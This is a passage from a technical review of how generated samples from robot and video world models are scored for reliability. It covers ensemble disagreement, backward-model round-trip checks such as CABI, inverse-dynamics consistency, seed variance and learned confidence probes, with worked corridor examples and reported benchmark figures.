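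The shared trunk is another likely cause of the narrow spread in RWM-U. Each member shares 89% of its parameters with all the others. The five heads read the same summary of the past, so any information the trunk has lost is missing from all of them. Singh trained separate models for comparison and tested both designs on two unseen recordings, rolling out each member on its own. Over 100 steps, 60% of the errors fell within the spread of five separate models, compared with 46% for five heads on a shared trunk. In a larger test that held out each recording once, the figures were 48% for three separate models and 42% for five heads.

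Separate models have more parameters in total, and Singh could not establish that separation itself caused the improvement. Even with separate models, the squared error at one step was 2.6 times what their spread implied. Some of this error is probably like that in the corridor example, where every member shares the same wrong assumption, so training them more independently would not reveal it.

### A variance that shrinks to zero

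Singh found a separate fault in the variance that each RWM-U head predicts. The released code doesn't use the loss of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. It draws a sample from the predicted distribution, μ + σz with z a standard random number, and takes the squared distance to the recorded outcome y. Averaged over z, this loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²

A smaller σ always lowers this loss, whatever the recordings contain, so the minimum is at σ = 0. The loss would therefore push the predicted variance down even in a noisy environment, though Li and colleagues had read the low variance as a sign that the environment had little randomness. In a test on artificial data with known noise, the released design predicted a standard deviation 22 times too small. With the Gaussian loss, the same design recovered the noise almost exactly.

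The fault didn't affect the robots' policies, because the penalty uses only the spread of the means. It would matter to anyone who computed other scores from such a model, because the largest predicted variance would be close to zero everywhere and the total variance would be almost entirely disagreement.

### How far the audit reaches

Singh tested one robot with one gait on flat ground, using one dataset, and trained no policy. The audit therefore doesn't show how much the wrong scale would hurt a policy's performance. The success of RWM-U on real robots suggests that a good ranking and a well-chosen penalty weight can be enough for some tasks.

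There is no record of the released model's training data, which may have included the ten recordings. The software's own rollouts for policy training also work differently from the one Singh measured, because they advance each imagined environment with a single ensemble member. Singh did not test these rollouts, so the 4.6% figure may not describe the samples that the policies learned from.

Singh also tried to correct the scale by multiplying the spread by a different factor for each rollout length. With factors fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth, the released model came close to the target of 68% at every length. Large errors were still too common. Over 100 steps, 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, compared with the expected 95%. Results were mixed for models tested on recordings they had never seen.

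### When disagreement falls as the error grows

RWM-U predicts physical quantities such as joint angles. Many image-based world models instead predict a compressed code, and ranking their samples by ensemble disagreement can fail too. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the world model of Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from images. They trained the model five times on each of four simulated control tasks and added an ensemble of five small networks that predict the next code.

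They then ran 50-step rollouts from starting states chosen for very low or very high disagreement. An extra decoder turned the codes into body positions. They ran the same actions in the simulator to find the true positions.

The physical error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but the ensemble's disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. In those from unfamiliar states, it started high and quickly fell to the same low level.

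Some of this fall in disagreement was likely anyway, because the team chose the unfamiliar states for their unusually high disagreement. The rollouts from familiar states are clearer evidence. Their error grew without any initial peak in the score, so how the states were chosen can't explain why disagreement didn't reflect the growing error.

Berger and colleagues propose that well-recorded regions act as attractors, so a rollout that has gone wrong drifts back towards codes that the training data covers well, where the ensemble members agree. Suppose such a model, in the corridor example, moved an agent from the wall at position 7 to the code for position 3. The three members from the earlier example would predict the next step with a spread of only 0.008, although the agent would still be at the wall, four units away. Each later prediction could follow correctly from the imagined position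 and still be wrong about where the agent is.

The attractors may also make the policy look better than it is. Across all the imagined rollouts that Dreamer would use for training, the model tended to predict higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. Much of the recorded experience comes from fairly successful behaviour, so a failing rollout that drifts back towards it can look successful.

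For comparison, Berger and colleagues ran a state-based ensemble on a simulated running robot. From an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so the score flagged the failure. This comparison rests on plots of example rollouts, and the two kinds of model were tested on different versions of the task. The team treats the attractor as an observation that still needs a formal explanation. The observation fits a result in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026), where disagreement in a Dreamer model ranked errors well near the training data and less well further away.

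A high score anywhere in a rollout therefore makes every later sample suspect. A filter that checks each transition separately may reject the step where the rollout left the training data but accept the steps after it returns. Scoring each step by the highest disagreement so far, or by the running total, avoids this. Neither method catches rollouts that go wrong while the ensemble agrees throughout.

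### Choosing an ensemble

Ensembles usually have five members. Chua and colleagues found five sufficient in all their experiments, but they judged this by the planner's performance. A spread estimated from five predictions is noisy. If the predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third, compared with about a sixth for twenty members. Extra members make the score steadier and so can improve the ranking of samples with similar scores, but they can't correct an error that all members share.

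Separate models are preferable to heads on a shared trunk if the budget allows, because their errors can differ more. For neural networks, a reasonable default is to give each member different starting weights and a different data order. If the members turn out too similar, bootstrapping is worth trying, though it gives each one less data. Members with different architectures might differ in more than the errors that remain after training. In the corridor example, though, even very different networks could all fit the recordings without representing a wall.

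In a rollout, each ensemble member should continue from its own predictions if the score has to reflect accumulated error. Feeding the average prediction back to every member is simpler and still common; *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization* does this. The score then measures disagreement at the latest step only, which may be enough for a penalty on individual transitions. In separate rollouts, all members should receive the same actions. If the policy chooses actions based on each member's predicted state, the actions soon differ between members, and part of the spread then comes from the policy.

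The compute an ensemble needs depends mostly on the size of the model. N separate models need N times the training and N predictions for every sample. That is practical for a small state-based model, and sharing a trunk reduces the compute further. In Singh's comparison, five separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters as five heads on one trunk. Five copies of a video model with 16 billion parameters would have 80 billion. A small ensemble on top of one large model, like the one Berger and colleagues used, avoids most of this extra compute. But its members all depend on the same codes, so they can agree on the next code even when the codes no longer match the real scene.

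## Scoring samples by reverse checks

A reverse check scores a generated sample by running a second model backwards from the predicted state and measuring how far the result is from the original starting state. A large gap means at least one of the two models is wrong or the step can't be undone. A small gap is weaker evidence because both models learn from the same recordings. A wrong prediction can pass the check if the backward model makes a matching mistake.

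### A round trip through two models

The forward model f predicts the next state from a state and an action. The backward model b receives that predicted state and the same action, and predicts the state before:

ŝ′ = f(s, a)

s̃ = b(ŝ′, a)

deviation = ‖ s̃ − s ‖

Nobody has observed the true next state s′, but the start s is known, so there is something to compare with. (From the second step of a rollout onwards, the start is itself a prediction, and the check then tests only the latest step.)

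The deviation mixes two errors:

s̃ − s = [ b(ŝ′, a) − b(s′, a) ] + [ b(s′, a) − s ]

The first bracket is the forward model's error after passing through the backward model. The second is the backward model's own error when it starts from the true next state. The deviation reflects the forward error only if the second bracket is small, so the backward model has to be accurate in the same places where the forward model's accuracy is in doubt. If both brackets are large, they can cancel and leave a small deviation.

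Researchers first trained backward models for purposes other than scoring samples. Some used them to generate paths leading to a chosen state, and Aminmansour and colleagues used one to keep untrained values out of the learning targets. Lai and colleagues' 2020 method, Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization, runs rollouts in both directions to reduce compounding errors. A ten-step stretch can consist of five steps forwards and five backwards from one real state. If the one-step error is 0.01 and the Lipschitz constant is 1.1 in both directions, the worst-case error is 0.06, compared with 0.16 for ten steps forwards.

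### CABI, step by step

In *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It*, Lyu, Li and Lu (2022) used the second model to check the first. Their method, CABI, adds generated samples to a fixed set of recordings for offline learning.

1. Train a forward and a backward model on the recordings. Each is an ensemble of seven networks. The five that do best on held-back data stay in use, and a random one of them makes each prediction.
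2. Train two action generators that imitate the recordings. One proposes an action for a given state, and the other proposes an action that could have led to it.
3. Generate rollouts forwards from recorded states and backwards from recorded next states.
4. After each step, run the opposite model and measure the deviation.
5. Sort each batch by deviation and keep the 20% with the smallest.
6. Add these samples to the recordings and train a policy with any offline method that needs no world model.

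CABI keeps a fixed fifth of each batch, which avoids having to choose a cut-off for every dataset. But it keeps that fifth even when every sample is bad, and discards the rest even when every sample is good.

Lyu and colleagues first tried the check in RiskWorld, a square in which an agent moves by small steps. The agent loses 3 points for entering a circle in the middle and gains 1 point in the area near one corner. They recorded 10,000 steps of random movement. Entering the circle ends the episode, so no recorded step starts inside it.

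They then generated 10,000 samples with each of three methods. The forward model alone put many samples inside the circle. The backward model alone also put many there, and many others outside the square, where the agent can never be. With the check, the samples avoided both places.

An agent can enter the circle but cannot continue from inside it, so a sample that shows the penalty can be a useful warning. The plots therefore show that the check removes unfamiliar samples, but not that it can tell true predictions from false ones.

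### The robot-hand results

The main test used twelve datasets from Adroit, the part of D4RL where a simulated robot hand hammers nails, opens doors, twirls pens and moves balls. The policies learned with BCQ, an offline method that keeps actions close to the recorded ones. The table gives the total of the twelve scores, and its last column leaves out one dataset, the expert recordings of moving a ball.

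| Generated samples added | Total, twelve datasets | Total without the ball dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 476.7 | 435.1 |
| Forward only | 520.6 | 447.7 |
| Backward only | 526.5 | 449.7 |
| Both directions, unchecked | 529.2 | 449.1 |
| Both directions, checked (CABI) | 607.0 | 501.1 |

About half of CABI's 130.3-point gain over BCQ (64.3 points) comes from the ball dataset. On the other eleven datasets, unchecked samples generated in both directions add only 14 points in total, while checked ones add 66. On human demonstrations of twirling a pen, BCQ scored 68.9 without generated samples, 49.6 with unchecked samples and 75.1 with checked ones.

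This protective effect is clearest in a test on the simulated Hopper robot. Lyu and colleagues used another offline method, TD3+BC, with medium-quality recordings and varied the share of generated samples they kept.

| Share of samples kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100.4 | 32.3 | 3.1 |

The check removed nearly all the damage, but the samples that passed it barely improved the scores. Over fifteen datasets of simulated walking and running, CABI raised the total score from 979.3 to 1020.7, an average of less than 3 points per dataset.

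### Compared with ensemble variance

Lyu and colleagues also compared the reverse check with keeping the 20% of samples on which the ensemble members disagreed least, using four of the twelve hand datasets. The totals below are sums of the scores on those four datasets.

| Generated samples added | Total, four datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 266.5 |
| All, unchecked | 295.1 |
| A random 20% | 258.9 |
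| The 20% with the lowest ensemble variance | 285.1 |
| The 20% with the smallest reverse deviation (CABI) | 315.5 |
| The same check, but with random actions | 248.0 |

CABI beat the ensemble filter by 30 points, and the ensemble filter did worse than no filter. But a random fifth of the samples totalled 36 points less than the full set, even though the average quality was the same. That gap must come from chance or from having fewer distinct samples, so CABI's 30-point lead is weak evidence that the reverse check ranks samples better. The comparison may also have favoured CABI, because it used the share of real data chosen for CABI.

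The last row suggests that the check alone is not enough. When random actions replaced the imitated ones, the total was lower than with no generated data, even though the check was still applied. Part of CABI's success therefore seems to come from generating samples near the recordings.

Lyu and colleagues distrust ensemble variance because the ensemble's members can all make the same mistake. Their own backward model can likewise share the forward model's mistakes, since both learn from the same data.

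### The corridor in reverse

In the corridor illustration, the recordings cover positions 0 to 5 and the forward model has learned s + a. A backward model fitted to the same recordings learns s′ − a. The two are exact inverses, so every round trip returns to its starting position.

At the wall, the forward model predicts that a full step right from 7 leads to 8. The backward model maps 8 back to 7, so the deviation is 0. The true next position is 7, which the backward model would have mapped to 6, so the two brackets in the formula are +1 and −1 and cancel. The sample passes, although position 8 doesn't exist. This check gives every sample in the corridor the same perfect score, whereas ensemble disagreement rose somewhat towards the wall in the earlier example.

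Better data create the opposite problem. Suppose the recordings cover the whole corridor, and the forward model has learned the wall correctly. A full step right from any position between 6 and 7 now ends at 7, so the endpoint doesn't determine where the agent started. If the starts are equally common, a backward model that minimises squared error returns their average, 6.5.

| Recorded positions | Full step right from | Prediction | True next position | Backward result | Deviation |
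|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 to 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 0 to 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 to 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

If the generated samples are full steps to the right from positions spread evenly over the corridor, six sevenths of them are free moves with a deviation of 0. These moves would fill the 20% of samples that CABI keeps, so it would discard nearly all the samples that show the effect of the wall.

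The same thing happens whenever different pasts lead to one outcome. A block that has slid to rest could have started from many places, and so could a cup lying on the floor. CABI's backward model predicts a spread as well as a mean, so in principle a wide spread could show that many starts are possible. Dividing the deviation by that spread might keep some correct samples at the wall from being rejected, but CABI uses the plain distance.

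### Recovering the action from generated frames

For video, recovering the action is often easier than recovering the whole earlier image. An *inverse dynamics model* estimates the action taken between successive frames. If the estimate differs from the commanded action, the generated video probably doesn't show what that action would do.

This version can fail in the same way, as in the corridor example. For the false step from 7 to 8, an inverse model trained on free movement infers a move of +1, which matches the command, so the mismatch is 0. For the true outcome, in which the agent stays at 7, the model infers a move of 0, so the mismatch is 1. The check therefore ranks the false sample above the true one.

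*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh et al., 2026) applies the idea to models that generate a sequence of robot actions together with a video of the expected result. Its selector, WISE, draws four such pairs at each decision and executes the actions from the pair with the highest total score. The total is the sum of three scores between 0 and 1, which measure whether the actions are smooth and within the robot's limits, whether they match the video, and how much task progress the final frame shows.

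WISE scores how well the recovered movements match the proposed ones by averaging two numbers. The first is exp(−L), where L is the average difference between the recovered and proposed movements, in standard deviations. The second is the share of steps on which the gripper is open in both or closed in both.

In 50 trials on RoboLab, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, executing a single unselected candidate succeeded 3 times. Selecting by the match alone gave 8 successes, by task progress alone 10, and by all three scores 12. These numbers are too small to show much about the match by itself. In a larger test on LIBERO, with 2,000 trials per method, WISE raised success from 75.1% to 78.3%, but selecting by progress alone reached 77.4%. The 0.9-point difference is about one standard error, so any benefit the match added was too small for the test to detect.

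The inverse model for RoboLab was trained on 21,000 recordings of real robots but was used to judge generated video of simulated scenes, so some of the mismatches it found may have been its own errors. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that a good match shows only that the two parts of a generated pair agree with each other, and that the real outcome can still differ.

### Stopping rollouts that drift

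*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a robot policy would do in reality by running it inside a video model, and uses recovered actions to decide when a rollout is no longer worth continuing. The model learned from 381 hours of a robot clearing a table. It both generates frames from actions and recovers actions from frames, so the check needs no second model.

After every 16 actions, the network estimates the actions from the frames it generated. The rollout stops if these estimates differ from the commanded actions by more than 0.02 on average, a threshold the team set using 30 held-out trajectories. They tested seven policies, each with three measures of success. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.929 with this rule and 0.871 without it.

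| Threshold | Rollouts stopped | Correlation, familiar task | Correlation, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 0% | 0.956 | 0.853 |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.974 | 0.881 |
| 0.02 | 4.9% | 0.984 | 0.870 |
| 0.01 | 10.2% | 0.941 | 0.902 |

A strict threshold helped on the new task, in which the robot had to put each kind of object where the other kind used to go. It hurt results on the familiar task, probably because it cut short rollouts that would have correctly ended in success. The best threshold therefore depends on how far the policy strays from the training data. Each correlation in the last two columns is based on only nine or twelve points, so the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

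Tseng and colleagues treat the score as an indicator of reliability, not a probability of error. The network learned to recover actions from real frames, but during a rollout its input is generated frames. Using one network for both directions also makes shared mistakes more likely, although the experiment didn't measure this.

### Rewarding actions a robot could carry out

A video generated from a written instruction has no commanded action to compare against, so *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether a robot could carry out the actions recovered from the video. Its method, EVA, recovers the joint positions from each generated video and penalizes jerky motion and speeds or accelerations beyond the robot's limits. It then trains the video generator with reinforcement learning to avoid these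 penalties.

Human raters found the robot's motion plausible in 91.4% of the videos after this training, up from 70.5%. The share with plausible object contact rose much less, from 83.3% to 86.2%, and the share that followed the instruction hardly changed. When executed in 21 simulated tasks, the recovered actions succeeded 52.3% of the time, up from 45.8%. Success also rose by 6.2 points with a separately trained inverse model that wasn't used in the rewards, so the generator hadn't merely learned to exploit one inverse model's errors.

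EVA also offers rare evidence on how useful generated video is as training data. The team trained the same robot policy on equal amounts of video from the original and the improved generator, with actions recovered from the frames. The average success rate on three tasks was 54.3% with the original generator's videos and 63.7% with the improved generator's.

An incorrect sample can still score well here. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a nearly motionless robot receives almost no penalty, and that a wrong interaction with an object can still produce smooth movements within the limits.

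### Consistent about the wrong object

Recovered actions describe the robot's body and can leave out everything it touches. In one generated video, Amigo and colleagues saw a box jump into the robot's hand. If the hand moved as commanded, an inverse model would recover the commands correctly and the sample would pass.

*Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) identified a related failure in models that generate actions and video together. Agreement between the two was strongly associated with task success, but failed attempts with little motion could also look highly consistent, because a nearly still scene leaves little room for mismatch. The paper calls this effect *background collapse*.

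*IMPLY* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) tested whether consistency can reveal a model that ignores the object in front of it. A puck strikes an object on a table, and the object slides a distance that depends on its mass and friction. A world model predicts the slide for five speeds. The researchers then search a table of simulated pushes for the one mass and friction that best explain all five predictions. The remaining error is the model's self-disagreement.

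They first constructed four models with known faults and tested them on 200 objects. The anchored score in the last column adds two real pushes of the same object to the fit, so the predictions have to describe that particular object, not just some single object.

| Constructed model | Error in predicted slide | Self-disagreement | Anchored disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the object | 0 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
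| Imagines a slightly different object each time | 0.368 | 0.310 | 0.276 |
| Always predicts a typical slide for the speed | 0.368 | 0.006 | 0.165 |
| Predicts that the object never moves | 6.516 | 4.715 | 4.114 |

The model that always predicts a typical slide is as wrong as the model whose predictions contradict each other. Its self-disagreement is still almost as low as the perfect model's, because all its predictions fit a single typical object, though not the one on the table. The two real pushes make it easier to tell apart from the perfect model, raising the AUROC from 0.70 to 1.00.

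Self-disagreement caught the model in which nothing moves, because no combination of mass and friction in the table would keep an object still after a hard push. A check that matches actions to frames can therefore miss a motionless video that a fit to the object's physics catches.

The effect also appeared in a real model. Mehta and Baviskar adapted V-JEPA 2-AC, a video model that predicts compressed codes, and gave it two earlier pushes of each object. Its predictions then varied with the object as they should, with a correlation of 0.91. When they gave it pushes of a different object instead, the correlation was 0.05. Self-disagreement was lower with the right pushes for only 52% of the 300 objects, close to the 50% expected by chance. The anchored score was lower with the right pushes for 73%.

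The anchored score also had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the prediction error, whichever pushes the model was trained on. It requires a suitable simulator and being able to push the real object twice. The same remedy would work in the corridor only if the real observation were made at the wall, because two more recorded steps between positions 0 and 5 would fit the false model.

### Cycles that predict the past

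Some video systems predict earlier images, or at least their compressed codes, from later ones. *Cycle-World* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reverse model alongside a video generator. The generator produces a video in segments, and the reverse model uses each segment to predict the one before it. The distance between this prediction and the actual previous segment is an extra training loss. During generation, the system can also adjust a new segment to reduce this distance.

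The method comes with a theorem. Write z_n for the true segment, ẑ_n for the generated one, e_n for the distance between them and R for the reverse model. The cycle distance d_n is ‖ ẑ_(n−1) − R(ẑ_n) ‖. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Given a true segment, the reverse model's error in predicting its predecessor is at most ε.
- If two segments lie a distance D apart, the reverse model's predictions for them lie at least D/C apart.

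The error then satisfies

e_n ≤ C ‖ R(ẑ_n) − R(z_n) ‖ ≤ C ( d_n + e_(n−1) + ε )

The first step uses the second assumption. The second step applies the triangle inequality along the path from R(ẑ_n) to R(z_n) through the generated predecessor and then the true one.

In the corridor with no data at the wall, the backward model maps the true position 7 back to 6 when it should return 7. So ε is 1, and the bound allows an error of 1 even though the cycle distance is 0. The actual error is also 1. Once the recordings include the wall, ε is at least 0.5, because no backward model can distinguish the starts that lead to 7.

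The second assumption fails whenever one past has several possible futures, which happens when the agent can make choices or the world is random. An accurate reverse model has to map all these futures to the same past, so no finite C satisfies the assumption. The theorem therefore applies best to smooth motion that never branches or loses information. Even then, a smaller cycle distance lowers the upper bound on the error but not necessarily the error itself.

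Su and colleagues measured the quality of generated videos, but not how closely they matched real outcomes. On VBench, a general test of video quality, Cycle-World scored 82.88 for 60-second videos, barely above the 82.62 of LongLive, an existing model for long videos. Physical plausibility improved more, from 61.94 to 69.40 on the VideoPhy test. The training loss alone gave 68.70, and the adjustment during generation alone gave 65.67. These results suggest that the cycle discourages impossible-looking events, such as objects that vanish, but they don't show that a video that passes the cycle check predicts what a robot's action will do.

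### Undoing a sequence of actions

Another kind of reverse check needs no backward model. The forward model carries out a sequence of actions, then the opposite actions in reverse order, which should bring the agent back to where it started. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested video models for robot navigation this way in *World Models as Group Actions*. They also checked that a command to stand still changes nothing, and that two ways of splitting up the same movement end in the same place.

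They estimated the camera's position from the generated frames and measured how far it ended from where it should have been, in a unit that combines position and direction. They then trained each model further with penalties for breaking the three rules. The table gives the errors for the Navigation World Model (NWM), the better of the two models they tested, on outdoor recordings from the RECON dataset.

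| Test | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Move, then undo the movement | 2.29 | 1.95 |
| Same movement, split differently | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The error for standing still is nearly as large as the error for undoing a movement. Much of the apparent failure to return may therefore be general drift or noise in the position estimates. After the extra training, repeated rollouts with the same actions also stayed closer together, which suggests that the penalties made the model steadier in general.

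A model in which nothing ever moves would pass all three tests perfectly, so they are useful only alongside a test that actions have an effect. The tests can also give the wrong result near obstacles. In the real corridor, a full step right from 6.5 is stopped by the wall at 7, and a full step left then ends at 6. A model that correctly includes the wall would therefore fail by half a unit, while the model without a wall would return to 6.5 and pass. These tests suit movement through open space, which is the case the paper studies.

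### When the action itself is wrong

All these checks assume that the model received the action the tester intended. Apon, Hasan and Rahman's audit, *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (November 2026), found that NWM's published code breaks this assumption. Its rollout code converts movements into input numbers differently from its training code. The two versions agree on the first prediction of a rollout, so a one-step test doesn't detect the difference.

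The rollout code prepares actions differently from training in three ways. It measures every movement relative to the robot's first heading instead of its current one, adds a constant offset only to the first movement, and can make the heading jump by a full turn. Preparing the actions as in training, without changing the model, reduced the average image error on RECON by 42%. Correcting only the offset increased the error.

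In another test, Apon and colleagues generated one future from a recording's own actions and four from the actions of other recordings. With the published code, the future from the recording's own actions was the closest to the real final image in 15 of 50 cases, compared with 10 expected by chance. With corrected inputs, it was the closest in 40. Someone running a reverse check on the futures from the published code could have found many mismatches and blamed the model rather than the inputs.

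The offset matters most for the stand-still test. In the training code, an input of zero means moving forward by about 1.25 waypoint spacings, the dataset's unit of distance. After the first prediction, however, the rollout code uses zero for a robot that isn't moving. If *World Models as Group Actions* prepared its test actions this way, part of the drift it measured may be the forward motion that the model learned to associate with zero. The audit didn't examine those tests, so this is only a possibility.

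Apon and colleagues also used an inverse dynamics model to estimate the paths in the generated videos. With corrected inputs, these paths were on average 1.39 metres closer to the recorded ones. But the inverse model had failed a test of forward motion set in advance, so the team treated this result as exploratory. Most of the video checks described above rely on a similar estimator of actions or positions. Before using its output as a score, one can test it on held-back real recordings, where the true actions are known, although accuracy there doesn't guarantee accuracy on generated frames. The audit also recommends comparing the training and evaluation code for actions, on paths long enough to need more than one prediction.

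## Scoring samples from a single large model

Developers of video world models usually have only one model, because training several costs too much. They can still measure how stable its predictions are, train a small network to estimate its errors, or compute how far a sample lies from the training recordings. These scores often rank samples well, but most depend on the same data the model was trained on, so they can miss errors in situations that data doesn't cover.

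Hansen and Wang needed 58 GPU days to train a model with 350 million parameters, which is small for video. Training an ensemble of five such models would take 290 GPU days. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) called ensembles broadly impractical for video models with billions of parameters.

### Three ways a generated video goes wrong

Hansen and Wang (June 2026) traced hallucinations to different parts of the model. Their 427 hours of video contain 65,600 trajectories from random, expert and human control. They trained on 200 of the 210 tasks and kept ten aside as unseen tasks. They distinguish three failures:

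- **Wrong scene.** The encoder and decoder turn an unfamiliar image into a familiar one, as with the maze that acquired another maze's walls.
- **Ignored action.** The model predicts much the same future whatever the agent does. To find this failure, the researchers shuffled the actions between samples. They counted actions as ignored if the prediction error rose by no more than 10%.
- **Impossible event.** Something happens that the environment doesn't allow, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point. They counted a rollout as diverging if its images were no closer to reality than the last real frame repeated throughout.

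The first failure happens before the model predicts anything, so a developer can find it by comparing a real frame with its reconstruction. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls by 10 decibels when the average squared pixel error grows tenfold. Reconstructions scored 38.3 dB on ten tasks from the training set and 17.3 dB on the ten unseen tasks, so the squared error was roughly 120 times larger on the unseen tasks. Wan 2.1, an off-the-shelf encoder and decoder trained on far more video, scored about 36.5 dB on both sets, so the narrow training data of the model's own encoder seems to explain most of the drop.

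### Three signals that need no labels

The model generates a frame by starting from random noise and removing it in eight steps. The result is a code ẑ, which the decoder turns into an image. Hansen and Wang derived three signals from this process:

u_r = ‖ ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ)) ‖

u_f = average of ‖ x̂_(k+1) − x̂_k ‖ over the second half of the steps

u_s = variance of ẑ across N random seeds

The *re-encoding residual* u_r measures how much a code changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. If the decoded image is unlike anything the encoder has learned to represent, the second code will differ from the first. The residual (after the correction described below) was about three times as high on the unseen tasks as on the familiar ones. A wrong scene copied exactly from the training data could still have a low residual, because the encoder handles familiar scenes well.

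The *denoising instability* u_f uses the model's estimate x̂_k of the finished code at each step. If the context and the action determine the next frame clearly, the estimate should settle early. The *seed variance* u_s comes from repeating the whole generation with different starting noise, keeping the past frames and the action fixed.

A lot of movement in a scene raises all three signals even when the prediction is right. The researchers therefore divided each signal by m, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next:

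u_norm = u / m

They tested the corrected signals on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. Each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error, measured relative to a baseline that repeats the last frame. The table gives the AUROC for two of the failures.

| Signal | Ignored action | Diverging rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding residual, corrected | 0.887 | 0.919 |
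| Denoising instability, corrected | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance, corrected | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Denoising instability, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion m alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |

Scene motion alone detected diverging rollouts almost as well as the best signal and slightly better than the re-encoding residual. The correlation of 0.80 between signal and error may therefore partly reflect motion, which affects both. In a nearly still scene, the last real frame is already a good prediction, so the rollout looks poor by this measure. Dividing by a small m also makes the signal large. The signals are more convincing for ignored actions, where motion alone did clearly worse.

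The results also combine 200 tasks, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between easy and hard tasks, which don't help someone filter samples for one robot. In this analysis, m is an average for each task, so dividing by it can't change the order of samples within a task. A developer should check how well the score ranks samples within their own task.

### Filling the gaps with data

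Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, and they tested two remedies. The first, *coverage-aware sampling*, draws training frames equally from every task. Sampling frames at random had given tasks with little video very little training, because the 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. After 30,000 further training steps for each part of the model, rollouts improved by 0.88 dB on average and all three signals fell. Reconstruction on the unseen tasks didn't improve (17.1 dB against 17.3), because resampling can't add scenes that are missing from the recordings.

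The second remedy collects new data where the signal is high. The agent tries action sequences in the world model, picks the one with the largest corrected re-encoding residual, and runs it in the real environment (here, a simulator). The researchers collected 50 trajectories this way for each unseen task, finetuned the model on them, and used it to plan. They repeated the finetuning and planning with data from other sources. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent acting at random gets 0.118.

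| Data used for finetuning | Planning score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by the re-encoding residual | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Finetuning on self-chosen data gave 90% of the score obtained with expert or human data. But the model already scored 0.276 before finetuning, and self-chosen data raised that score by 57% as much as expert data did. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences are unreliable.

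Finetuning on idle or random recordings lowered the planning score, even though it raised reconstruction quality to about 35 dB. The planner starts its search from the actions of a policy that imitates the training data. These recordings may have made that policy worse without making the world model worse, so the planning score doesn't measure the world model alone.

### Do random seeds measure ignorance or chance?

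Some methods treat videos generated from different seeds as if they came from an ensemble. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) averages the variance over the d features of the predicted code:

U = (1/d) Σ Var(ẑ_i)

In *How Confident are Video Models?*, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) divided the uncertainty of text-to-video models into two parts. They classed the vagueness of the prompt as aleatoric and measured it by having a language model write ten more detailed versions of each prompt. They classed the spread among ten videos made from each detailed version as epistemic, so one score requires 100 videos.

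This classification is doubtful when the outcome really is random. Even a perfectly detailed description of a die being thrown doesn't determine which face comes up, so a good model should produce different faces across samples. Unlike an ensemble, repeated samples from one model show only the noise it predicts, which can include errors it has learned.

In the slippery version of the corridor illustration, if the model has learned the scatter, its samples have a standard deviation of 0.058 everywhere. This includes a full step right from position 7, where the samples centre on 8, beyond the wall. Seed variance correctly measures the real randomness but does not show that these samples are impossible.

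Video models don't reliably reproduce known odds. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine scenes with known odds, such as dice, roulette and balls falling through pegs. Each model generated 32 videos of each scene, with only the seed changed. Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos, 28 differed significantly from the true odds. Most models produced a few outcomes far too often, and Google's Veo 3.1 showed the same die face every time. With 32 videos, the test detects only large deviations, so the other 16 combinations may also be wrong.

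The spread also depends on how the user runs the model. Many video generators have a guidance setting that controls how closely the output follows the prompt. In the one model that let them change this setting, Sadeghi and colleagues found that weaker guidance produced more varied outcomes but also more unusable videos. The guidance setting can therefore change seed variance without changing what the model has learned.

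The spread among generated samples is most useful for detecting gaps in what the model has learned when the state and action almost determine the next frame, as in many simulated control tasks, because the spread then comes mostly from the model. Where the environment is random, one could compare the generated spread with the spread among outcomes recorded in similar situations, but this is impossible where no such recordings exist.

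### Training a confidence estimate

Another approach is to learn the size of the error from recordings where the true next frames are known. C3 (Mei and colleagues, December 2025) adds a small network, called a *probe*, to a video model. The probe takes the model's internal features as input and estimates, for each element of the predicted code, the probability q that the element is within ε of its true value. Working on codes takes less computation than working on pixels, and a decoder can turn the estimates into a heat map over the image.

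Let y be 1 if the element is within ε of the truth and 0 otherwise. One version of C3 minimises the *Brier score*, (q − y)². If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

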